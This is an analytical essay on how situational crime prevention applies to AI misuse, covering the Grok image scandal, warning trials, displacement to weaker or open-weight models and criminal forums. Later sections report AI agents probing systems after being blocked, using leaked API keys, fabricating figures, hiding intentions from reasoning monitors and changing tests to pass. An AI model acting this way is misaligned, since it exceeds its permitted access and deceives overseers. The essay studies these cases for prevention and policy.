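The European Commission's investigation was still open on December 3, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok, and had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" in one of them. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the week of December 3, though Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new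 rule more than enforcement of its existing ones.

These cases put pressure on X as the place manager (technique 9). X needed that pressure because it benefited from the attention. On January 6, its head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the pictures.

### Ten techniques and their counterparts

Nine of the ten techniques in the last two columns have some counterpart in an AI product, though three apply mainly where users can see one another.

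| No. | Technique | Nearest counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Reduce frustration and stress | Fewer false refusals, with reasons and a way to appeal | Well |
| 17 | Avoid disputes | Letting people block edits of their own photos | Only where users meet |
| 18 | Reduce emotional arousal | Not promoting sexual modes; calm replies to angry users | Well |
| 19 | Neutralise peer pressure | No likes or public replies on altered photos | Only where users meet |
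| 20 | Discourage imitation | Private results and quick removal | Mainly where users meet |
| 21 | Set rules | Usage policies | Well |
| 22 | Post instructions | A notice when someone uploads a photo | Well |
| 23 | Alert conscience | A warning before or after a harmful request | Well |
| 24 | Assist compliance | A lawful alternative, or a referral to a helpline | Well |
| 25 | Control drugs and alcohol | None | Not at all |

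A provider can't tell whether a customer is drunk. It could delay certain requests to give people time to reconsider, but this would also slow down sober customers.

### Provocations

xAI never tested a measure against provocation, but events in late December came close to testing the reverse. The owner of the platform joined in, and requests multiplied. On January 2 Musk wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. Wortley would call this a permission, because it suggests that the behaviour is normal and that the person in charge doesn't mind.

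Cornish and Clarke could answer that Musk advertised an opportunity. Many users may not have known that Grok could edit photos until they saw him do it. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The trend was also already growing, so some of the fourteenfold rise might have happened without him. AI Forensics' sample starts six days before his post, and more than half its images show people in minimal clothing. This suggests he increased the volume more than he changed what people asked for.

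The public replies made the misuse easy to imitate. Each one showed an example of a request and proof that it worked, and often drew an audience that found it funny. Quick removal would have discouraged imitation, as the rapid repair of vandalism does, but X was slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still online on January 15, about a week after the sampling period ended.

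xAI could have sent each picture only to the person who asked for it. That would have removed the audience along with the example, and spared the victim some of the humiliation. It would also have made the abuse harder to discover. Victims, journalists and researchers knew about the pictures on X because they could see them, whereas the app and website produced more graphic material with far fewer witnesses. A company that makes results private therefore has to replace this natural surveillance (technique 7) with monitoring of its own.

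Disputes and peer pressure matter less on most AI services than on X. A programmer who sends requests through an API has no other customer to quarrel with or impress. On X, someone losing an argument could have Grok edit a photo to undress the other person and post the result where both people's followers could see it. Letting account holders forbid edits of their photos would help prevent this, though someone could still save the photo and upload it elsewhere.

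Any provider can frustrate its users. False refusals can annoy honest users, as biologists have found, and the South Korean man who threatened Anthropic's headquarters blamed an irritating answer. No one knows how often a badly worded refusal leads to deliberate misuse. A short explanation of a refusal is easy to give, but a detailed one may teach people how to reword the request.

The technique of reducing arousal also applies to how a provider markets its generator. Hughes and colleagues note that xAI promoted its generator as allowing sexual content with very few restrictions. Sexual images of consenting or imaginary adults can be lawful, so a provider may reasonably offer them. But advertising sexual content alongside a photo upload button encourages users to make sexual images of real people. A provider could separate the two features by disabling sexual modes whenever a photo of a real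 person is involved.

### Excuses

xAI already had a rule. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, and X warned in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Neither statement clearly covered a stranger in a bikini, which many users would not call pornographic and which was not clearly illegal everywhere. That left plenty of room for the excuse that it was only a joke.

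The January 14 rule was clearer because it named bikinis and applied regardless of the user's purpose, but a list of garments misses any it doesn't name, such as leotards. A rule based on consent would cover both. Grok can't check whether the woman in a photo has agreed, so the user would have to confirm that she has. Many users would lie, but having to do so would remove a mundane offender's excuse of not having thought about consent.

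Usage policies also come too early, because most users accept them when they open an account, perhaps a year before they misuse it. Grok users decide what to do with a photo when they upload it or type the request, so a two-line notice could appear then: "Only edit photos of people who have agreed. She may see this."

A model could assist compliance by offering to dress an invented character or change the background of a holiday photo instead. For someone looking for sexual images of children, the useful alternative is a confidential helpline.

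### Trials of warnings

The best evidence on warnings comes from outside AI. In 2014 the criminologist David Maimon and three colleagues reported two experiments with computers set up for intruders to break into. They randomly assigned the computers to show either a warning banner or nothing after a successful break-in. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502.

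Intrusions were significantly shorter when intruders saw the banner, but the intruders did not leave at once and the number of intrusions did not fall. The effect on repeat visits was weaker on computers with fast connections, which are worth more to an attacker. The Dutch factsheet on situational cybercrime prevention also found that banners shortened intrusions but had mixed effects on their number.

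An attacker may steal less in a shorter intrusion. With Grok, the offence took one request and a few seconds, so shortening it would not bring the same benefit. A warning there has to prevent the first request or the next one.

A trial published in 2022 is closer to the Grok case. Jeremy Prichard and colleagues, including Wortley, advertised a fake website for "barely legal" pornography. They randomly sent 419 visitors either straight to the entrance page or to one of four warnings, then recorded who still tried to enter.

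| What visitors saw | Share who tried to enter |
|---|---|
| No warning | 73% |
| Police can trace IP addresses | 35% |
| The material may be illegal | About 40% |
| All four warnings, range | 35–47% |

The strongest warning cut attempts by 38 percentage points. Each of the two groups compared had only about 80 to 100 people, so the true effect could plausibly lie between 24 and 52 points, but even 24 would be large. The researchers measured the effect in odds, and the odds of continuing were five times as high for visitors who saw no warning.

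The two messages about police and the law worked better than the other two, which were about harm to the people in the pictures or to the viewer. The trial therefore supports stating a rule and increasing the perceived risk more than appealing to conscience, although all four messages had some effect. The visitors had clicked on an advert for material at the edge of the law, so they were probably more hesitant than people who search for child abuse images. The researchers could not see whether those who turned back went to another site.

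The same group ran another randomised trial on a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual images of women. Again, men who saw a warning were less likely to go ahead.

Warnings can be used on a large scale. From 2022, the British version of Pornhub responded to searches for child abuse material with a warning and a chatbot that referred people to a helpline. An evaluation by the University of Tasmania found that in 82% of sessions that triggered the warning once, the user did not appear to search for such material again. The evaluation had no comparison group, so some of these users might have stopped anyway.

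No AI provider appears to have published a comparable trial, though one would be simple to run. The provider would refuse every prohibited request, so the research wouldn't involve giving anyone a harmful image. It would randomly choose between a plain refusal and one that mentioned the law, the victim or the chance of a ban, and count how many people tried again within a month. If 40% tried again after a plain refusal, the provider would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect a fall to 35%, a small number compared with the almost half a million images a day that Grok was producing at its peak.

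### Why committed users are different

Cornish and Clarke expected reducing provocations and removing excuses to do little against predatory offenders, who need neither a provocation nor an excuse. Such offenders read a warning mainly for information about the risk, and may decide to use a VPN.

Signs of such a group appear in *Adult Requests*, a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make pictures for them. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined activity there around the passage of the Take It Down Act, a US law against intimate images shared without consent. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86.1% asked for sexual images of someone who had not agreed to them.

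They compared the number of posts with a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without the law. Before the law passed, the section received fewer posts than the control. Afterwards it received about 3,300 more than the control on average, and the number kept rising through May 2025. The Act may not have caused all of this, because 4chan had just recovered from a hack and a large deepfake forum closed in the same period. Even so, the new law and the publicity around it did not deter these users.

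## Where blocked users go: weaker services and downloadable models

The 4chan users who kept asking for sexual images of real people after the Take It Down Act had no intention of giving up. Since the 1970s, critics of situational prevention have argued that offenders in general will go elsewhere when a lock or a guard blocks them, because it doesn't change what they want. If they all did, refusing a harmful request would protect only the provider's reputation.

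### The evidence from other crimes

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of situational measures. A single evaluation could check for several kinds of displacement, such as a move to another street or a switch to another type of crime. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks down the results of 572 such checks.

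| What could change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement was therefore far from inevitable, and crime fell beyond the protected targets about as often as it moved. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare the two effects, when crime did move to another place, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction at the protected targets, so the measures still reduced crime overall.

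These totals are less reassuring for online services, because two-thirds of the diffusion was to nearby places. In the 300 checks that were not about place, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in only 17%. Burglars may avoid the streets around a police patrol because they overestimate how far it extends, and going further from home means learning a new neighbourhood. Someone whom Claude refuses can open a rival's chatbot in another browser tab.

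CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, later reviewed studies published up to March 2021 in *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 found some, and 30 of the 33 that looked for diffusion found it. Both shares are higher than in the 2009 review, partly because CREST counted a whole study as finding an effect if it showed a single sign of it. In one case, after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking because they could get round the checks. Verified access to AI models may likewise make approved users more attractive to criminals.

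Both reviews could have missed some displacement, because offenders may move to places where nobody collects data. AI providers have the same problem, since each sees only its own logs.

An early study of steering column locks shows how coverage affects displacement. Thefts fell immediately and stayed down in Germany, which required the locks on every car. England required them only on new cars, and thieves moved to older ones. AI companies have mostly followed the English approach by putting their strongest safeguards on their newest models.

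According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals are more likely than opportunists to look for a new target when blocked, and people who want money are more likely to do so than people acting on emotion. A company copying a model would therefore probably try another route, while a Grok user who wanted to make friends laugh might do something else.

### Moves between accounts and models

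Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that copied Claude's answers, behaved much like the English car thieves. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it made hacking puzzles from public data on software flaws and tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Anthropic saw Zhipu's staff switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The other company's model solved the puzzles and Opus mostly graded its answers, so Zhipu still got its solutions despite Fable's safeguards.

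Alibaba kept using the same models after Anthropic banned its first pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. Those accounts had used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to avoid detection. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, which it could do cheaply because resellers already had the accounts.

The platform for virologists that Anthropic banned in May 2026 automated displacement by sending sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Its developer knew that Claude's refusals annoyed customers. One pre-launch test checked that no forbidden request reached Claude. Claude had written much of this code because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Customers of such software may never see a refusal that would discourage them.

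Moving to another model can still make an offender less dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers drove the bird flu researcher to weaker models, which Anthropic judged incapable of expert-level biology. The harm a safeguard prevents is the difference between the harm someone could do with the blocked model and the harm they can do with the next best one available. That difference was probably large in the flu case but may have been small for Zhipu.

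These cases can't show how often blocked users move elsewhere, because Anthropic noticed the users only when they kept trying. A person who gives up after one refusal and a person who goes to a competitor leave the same record. Providers could learn more by comparing samples of refused requests with each other, but they would have to avoid exposing honest customers' conversations.

### Models that anyone can run

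A blocked user can also leave commercial services altogether by downloading an open-weight model and running it on a computer they control. Nobody then checks the user's identity, reads the requests or closes the account, so the setting has no place manager apart from the offender.

Some open models have few safeguards to bypass. The non-profit SaferAI gave Zhipu's GLM-5.2 a set of hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers can train a model to refuse, but users can undo this by training it a little further on examples of compliance.

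Most of the 25 techniques depend on control that the developer gives up at release.

| Aim | What the developer loses | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Increase effort | Identity checks, classifiers, lasting refusals | The cost and difficulty of running a large model |
| Increase risk | Logs, investigations, bans | Checks by hosting companies; police and victims who notice the crime |
| Reduce rewards | Control over what answers contain | Dangerous knowledge left out of training; action by banks and platforms |
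| Reduce provocations | Control over how the product displays and promotes results | Moderation on sites where people share results |
| Remove excuses | Warnings at the moment of use | Licence terms that forbid criminal use |

The largest open models need far more memory than a home computer has, so many people use them through hosting companies. A host can check its customers and run classifiers, which makes it a place manager like any other provider. But an offender can choose the most careless host, or rent computers and install the model privately.

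Most watermarks also disappear when people run their own model. The one in Claude's text, for example, depends on the software that picks each word, and these users can leave such software out.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data holds up better after the model is released than any other measure in the table, because users can't extract knowledge the model never learned. Filtering removes the target (technique 12).

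*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, tested how robust the method is. The researchers searched training text for terms linked to biological threats, then used a classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to remove. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text, then tried to teach them the removed material.

The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model had rarely held for more than a few dozen steps. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

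But the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the request or a search tool retrieved it. Filtering therefore does more to hinder a novice who doesn't know what to look for than an expert who can supply the right papers.

Later work has tried to filter out dangerous material while losing less of the useful material around it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest models, the filtering was equivalent to cutting the computing power used for learning medicine about 7,000-fold. They found that filtering worked better as models grew, which is encouraging because the models in both studies were far smaller than today's best.

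Hacking would be harder to filter out of training data than virology. A model can be excellent at programming without training on how viruses evade immunity, but attacking software takes much the same knowledge as repairing it. Filtering also protects the public only if every developer of a strong open model does it, and a developer can't recall an unfiltered model after releasing it.

### What a few months' delay buys

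How much these weaknesses matter depends on how good the downloadable models are. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months. The gap in Epoch's scores was similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months on October 16. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates overlap, so they don't show whether the gap has widened again since.

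Defenders can use these months to repair software. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw, the maintainers take two months to write and test a repair, and most users install it within another two. If an open model catches up after six months, most computers will already be protected, but if it catches up after three, attackers will have a month in which most are still vulnerable.

A security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, so attackers don't always have to wait for an open model to find the flaw. Firefox's developers publish some fixes before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In such cases, defenders gain more from shortening the wait between publishing a fix and shipping it than from keeping the best model restricted.

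Zhipu was preparing GLM 5.3 when it collected hacking solutions from American companies. Neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI measured how much those solutions contributed to the model. But the sequence suggests how displacement could spread harm, because what a blocked company extracts from a less protected service can end up in a model that anyone can download.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had made the dispute about restricting Claude Mythos irrelevant. He understood the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to believe that nobody could now reserve such capabilities for well-meaning users, and he agreed. He is probably right that no restriction will last, but a temporary one can still be worthwhile, because nobody can use a later open model to exploit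 the flaws that Project Glasswing's partners repaired while it was in place.

However, the delay is getting shorter. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's warning that defenders have less time to prepare, and that open models are much cheaper to run. A delay of a few months helps even less against biological weapons, because vaccines and treatments take longer to develop and distribute than software updates.

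### What criminals say to each other

If open models are so close behind, criminals may have abandoned ChatGPT and Claude for them. The best evidence on whether they have comes from the forums where criminals trade tools and advice.

Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from such forums for terms like "GPT" and "vibe coding" (programming by describing what you want to an AI). They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025, which software sorted into topics. Two researchers then read 3,203 of them closely, and one read over 20,000 further discussions.

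They found that criminals mostly used the same products as everyone else. They saw plenty of excitement about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of restrictions, but no significant evidence that these helped beginners write working tools. The apparent developers of one such product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

The researchers also found compelling evidence that safeguards make large-scale misuse harder for beginners. From late 2024, users complained that ways around mainstream models' safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to offline models, which developers can't update to block a known trick, but found them slower, less useful and demanding to run.

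Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for content that safeguards are meant to block. In 2023, one forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture, or $40 for fifty. If safeguards work, customers should have to pay more for what they can't easily make themselves, so a falling price would be a warning sign.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, reached similar conclusions from a smaller sample that included invitation-only forums. They selected 163 threads from the first seven months of 2025 and judged that about a third showed high technical skill. ChatGPT came up in 52.5% of the 61 threads about legal AI tools, DeepSeek in 27.9% and Claude in 19.7%. Forum members liked open models because they had fewer restrictions and left no record with a provider, but thought them much weaker than commercial ones. Many therefore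 focused on bypassing the safeguards on commercial models, and some bought stolen subscriptions.

Dupont and colleagues warn that some posters in their study may be undercover analysts, and that criminals may keep their most valuable methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see closed groups or people who only talk privately.

### Why other evidence looks worse

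Reports of abuse suggest a larger effect than the forums do. Hughes and colleagues cite an analysis of about 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. After the release, weekly reports immediately rose above the earlier trend by more than 1.12 million for addresses and about 722 for scams, and scam reports kept growing.

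An immediate jump is hard to attribute to AI, because criminals would have needed time to work out what ChatGPT could do for them. The method compares periods before and after a single date, so it also captures anything else that changed around then, including how many people or automated systems filed reports. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed earlier that month, which may have made investors more suspicious. The later growth in scams fits a gradual spread of AI better, but it also fits other explanations.

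Providers' reports are harder to dismiss, because they describe what users asked a model to do. Most of the 832 banned accounts Anthropic studied had been used to seek help with malware, and the Russian group GTG-20006 automated nearly every stage of its espionage. By contrast, Hughes and colleagues found almost no forum discussion of using AI agents to run criminal operations.

The sources disagree partly because they cover different people. Government spies have no reason to ask for advice on a public forum, and Anthropic chooses its most notable cases for publication. The forum archive also ends in December 2025, just as the period covered by Anthropic's September report begins, and models improved a great deal in between. The sources also address different questions, since AI can help some attackers a lot without changing how most cybercrime works, especially if most criminals already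 buy ready-made tools.

The forum studies support safeguards mainly as a way to discourage casual offenders. Researchers have drawn a similar lesson from police action against "booters", websites that knock other people's computers offline for a fee. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that if booters stopped being easy tools for teenagers and gamers and became a niche for committed criminals, "that alone would be a win".

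For AI, that benefit depends partly on open models being a poor substitute. The forum users who complained about offline models were writing in 2025 or earlier, and many were judging models they could run on their own computers. Since January 2026, the best open models have been only about four months behind the frontier on average. If hosts make such models as easy to use as ChatGPT, a refusal will discourage fewer people, including fewer casual users.

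## Where reasoning about an offender fails

A refusal discourages people only if they notice it and decide that going on isn't worth the trouble, whereas nobody can exploit a repaired software flaw, however determined they are. The 25 techniques include measures of both kinds. The difference matters more for AI than for car theft, because some people who misuse models are very hard to discourage, and software sometimes causes harm without being instructed to.

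### Preventing an act and changing a decision

As Cornish and Clarke recall, Clarke and his colleagues distinguished in 1976 between the material conditions that an act requires and the conditions that a person perceives as favourable. A window is either open or shut, but whether someone climbs through an open one depends partly on that person's skill and experience. Shutting the window prevents the act, whereas a sign warning of a camera has to change the person's decision, which it can do only if they read it and care.

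Many measures do both. One way to sort them is by what each would still achieve against an offender who ignored it.

| Aim | What still works on an offender who ignores it | Reliance on changing a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Increase effort | Blocked answers, approved-user lists | Low |
| Reduce rewards | Hidden reasoning, repaired flaws, withheld payments | Low to medium |
| Increase risk | Bans and arrests that follow detection | High |
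| Reduce provocations | Technical blocks on editing other people's photos | High |
| Remove excuses | Almost nothing | Almost total |

By this test, reducing rewards should rank above increasing risk. The case for the first row is also weaker than it looks, because a filter that experts can beat in a few hours depends partly on them giving up.

Measures that aim to change decisions rest on assumptions about the offender. Five that are reasonable for burglary are doubtful for AI.

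### When another attempt costs almost nothing

A program can reword a refused request and resend it within seconds, whereas a burglar who fails has lost an evening and risked arrest. If each automated attempt cost two cents, ten thousand attempts would cost $200. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about five months of full-time work. Offenders can also learn from refusals, as Storm-2139 did in finding ways around Microsoft's filter.

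AI agents sometimes look for another route when blocked, even if nobody told them to. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines 18 incidents in which agents broke rules without human direction. In one, the security service Cloudflare blocked an agent from downloading a file from an Australian health agency. Within minutes the agent probed the agency's systems for a flaw, and it then fetched the same public file from a test server. Agents in Anthropic's tests kept going for 10 to 34 hours, whereas some criminologists expect offenders to be impulsive.

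A provider can restore a penalty for failed attempts by charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does for some biology questions, or by suspending an account after a certain number of refusals.

Ekblom and Hirschfield (2014), in *Developing an alternative formulation of SCP principles*, point out a weakness in this approach. They call effort, risk and reward "interchangeable currency", because an offender may accept more effort and risk for a large enough reward. A charge of a few dollars might stop a prankster but would hardly deter a spy agency.

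### Offenders whom punishment can't reach

GTG-20006, the group that broke into hotel Wi-Fi companies, probably works for Russia's foreign intelligence service. If so, its members work for the state that could most easily arrest them.

*Modes of Prevention* (2026), a paper from the Police Foundation, a British policing think tank, argues that surveillance by security guards or cameras ultimately relies on the police and courts. If shoplifters expect nothing to happen after a guard catches them, the guard will probably deter fewer of them. A provider that monitors foreign spies is in much the same position.

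Monitoring can still prevent harm without an arrest if the provider quickly closes accounts and warns victims. For such offenders, the speed of that response is a better measure of monitoring than how much the monitoring frightens them.

The threat of arrest does not deter an AI agent either. A developer can penalise bad behaviour in training, but this can backfire. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for expressing bad intentions in their written reasoning. The models learned to hide the intentions and continued to misbehave, much as some human offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend. A developer that wants to use a model's reasoning to catch misconduct therefore has reason not to score that reasoning in training.

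### When one success is too many

If a city halves its burglaries, half as many households suffer. With a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the main concern is whether anyone succeeds at all. Suppose there are n attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

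1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If defences stop 99.9% of attempts, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If automation makes attempts ten times as common, defences have to be ten times as good to keep the overall risk the same.

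An "attempt" here means a whole attempt at an attack, and getting an answer from a model is only one step. If one offender in ten gets past the filter, and one in a hundred of those builds a working weapon, p is 0.001. Suppliers of laboratory materials could lower the one-in-a-hundred figure by checking their customers, without any change to the model. The table also shows that partial success is worth having, since cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 63% to 10% would be a very large gain even though 10% is far too high.

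The formula is wrong when attempts depend on each other. Suppose a filter has a 0.1% chance of having a hole that lets every attempt through, and otherwise blocks them all. Each attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success, but so do 1,000 attempts together, because they all succeed or all fail. Real filters fall somewhere between this case and fully independent attempts. In Marshall and colleagues' test, most models answered every dangerous biology question on one topic, which is an example of such a hole.

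Learning raises the risk that repeated attempts will eventually succeed. If the chance of success starts at 0.001 and doubles after every 100 attempts, 300 attempts have about a 50% chance of at least one success, compared with 26% without learning. Attackers can also learn from each other. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They and several hundred other agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days through a software store that they had turned into a message board. OpenAI attributes the scale of the attack to the agents pooling their work in this way.

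A provider can lower the risk by closing accounts. If it closes each account after 50 attempts and the offender can open only five, the offender gets 250 attempts and a 22% chance of success instead of 63%.

Situational prevention has some experience with rare and terrible crimes. Ekblom and Hirschfield worked on ways to stop people from scouting stations, shopping centres and stadiums before an attack. Guards can watch for scouting, and AI providers can similarly watch for preparation. But a fall in suspicious requests doesn't prove that the danger has fallen as much, because the one offender who matters may be among those who stopped asking.

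### Requests that reveal little

Unlike a shopkeeper, who can see a theft happen, a provider may see only a harmless-looking part of a crime, as when GTG-1002 divided its attacks into small tasks.

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, cites an experiment in which several AI agents got round safeguards against producing attack code by dividing up the work. Campedelli also imagines a team of agents committing financial fraud. One searches social media for susceptible people, another befriends them, a third obtains their login details and a fourth moves the money. If each agent ran on a different provider's model, the providers whose models did the searching and befriending would see little that looked criminal.

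Even a complete request can be ambiguous, because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. Verified access helps only with the people who apply for it, and many honest users will never apply.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to connect a victim's evidence of a crime to the model provider's records. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 but didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity but didn't connect them to the intrusion until July 20, about a week after the attack.

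Police have a similar problem with crimes that have no single moment or place. The Police Foundation cites stalking, grooming and long-running online fraud, and recommends looking at the whole course of behaviour. Crime scripts help here because they show where the separate pieces have to come together. In Campedelli's example of fraud, the bank sees the money move even if no AI provider recognises the plan. Providers could also compare records, but a shared database of suspicious requests would hold a lot of information about honest customers. It would also miss any step the offender ran on a downloaded model.

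### Harm that nobody intended

Guru and colleagues describe a hypothetical beginner who experiments with a programming agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread between computers on its own. The beginner has no criminal purpose, so a warning about the law or the victim might seem irrelevant. The program could still do serious damage if it escaped or somebody else found it.

An agent can also do something harmful that its user never asked for. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model received a request for data on earnings in a county. When it couldn't get the data, it searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked API keys and logged in with one. That didn't get it the data either, so it supplied nine figures and claimed to have copied them from a chart. Anyone who looked only at the victim's records would assume that a thief had used a stolen key.

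Campedelli distinguishes systems designed for crime from harm that emerges unexpectedly when agents interact. In the German petrol market, for example, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without anyone telling them to collude. It can be hard to hold anyone responsible for such harm, because the designer didn't intend it and the user may not have known about it. Campedelli also points out that agents lack the guilt and empathy that many theories of crime assume people have.

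These incidents don't show how often customers' agents behave this way. Most of the 18 that Lemieux and Abouzeid examined happened in training, tests or experiments, often without the safeguards that customers' requests pass through. The researchers were also limited to cases that somebody had noticed and disclosed.

An agent without a conscience can still respond to instructions. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave AI models 20 programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. To pass every test, a model had to cheat by changing the tests or writing code to satisfy the wrong one. Two Claude models never cheated, while the other five cheated in 65–100% of attempts.

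The researchers then tried two kinds of cue. They told some agents that a human auditor would review every file change, but the apparent effect was too weak to distinguish from chance after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In a later experiment, they added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, and none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 attempts.

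This is nearly the opposite of what Cornish and Clarke would expect of a committed human offender, who would care about the auditor and ignore the rule. Posting instructions (technique 22) may therefore work better on agents than on many people. But the original task told the agents both to follow the specification and that passing all the tests was what counted, and the extra sentence may have worked by resolving that conflict. The sentence would also be little use against a criminal, who writes the agent's instructions and can leave it out.

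More generally, Cornish and Clarke describe situational prevention as operating on an "unidentified offender", so a measure that removes the opportunity doesn't require anyone to know who the offender is or what they want. A test environment with no route to the internet contains a careless agent as well as a malicious one. OpenAI's test environment had such a route because the software store its agents could reach contained a flaw.

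### Providers that police their own customers

Situational prevention relies heavily on place managers, and their interests don't always match the public's. A shopkeeper loses money to theft, but an AI provider usually gets paid for misuse that harms someone else. Anthropic was presumably paid for the messages that Claude wrote for fake dating profiles, and X gained attention from Grok's sexualised pictures. Strict safeguards also cost money to run and can drive away honest customers.

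Providers still have reasons to act. A scandal, lawsuit or government order can cost far more than one criminal's subscription, and Anthropic accepted the loss of almost all biology work when it released Fable 5. But these pressures are strongest when outsiders learn of the misuse, and most of the evidence is in the provider's own records.

Anthropic's account of its test incidents shows how much outsiders have to take on trust. Its models had reached real computer systems during hacking exercises. In July 2026 the company reported three such incidents and mainly blamed the test set-up, partly because the models had said they thought they were in a simulation. A later review found a fourth that the first search had missed. In September the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards the idea that nothing was real. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this correction,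 which outsiders could not have made from the first report.

OpenAI's records have gaps too. Its monitors checked only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it disclosed. Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public records to trace agents' attempts to break into data providers back to March, two months before the earliest incident developers had disclosed.

The AI Security Institute's report on agents it tested in July is useful for estimating risk because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. Agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The institute had given them internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers. Providers could publish similar totals for misuse, such as how many accounts they reviewed for each one they banned, and let outside auditors check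 a random sample.

The law doesn't yet require much of this. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As Lemieux and Abouzeid read the law, it defines these incidents so narrowly that it would exclude nearly every case they studied.

### Proposed repairs

Ekblom and Hirschfield found that some of the 25 techniques, such as assisting compliance, did not suit highly motivated attackers. They replaced the five aims with eleven principles that all begin with D. They sorted the principles by whether each one mainly limits what the offender can do (practical, such as "defeat"), changes how the offender sees, thinks or feels (psychological, such as "deceive"), or helps to identify or catch the offender (personal, such as "detain").

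Reasoning about an offender requires a planner to explain why a safeguard should work. An identity check may keep out people without documents, worry those who have them, and help police trace a suspect. All three effects largely disappear when the offender has taken over a verified account.

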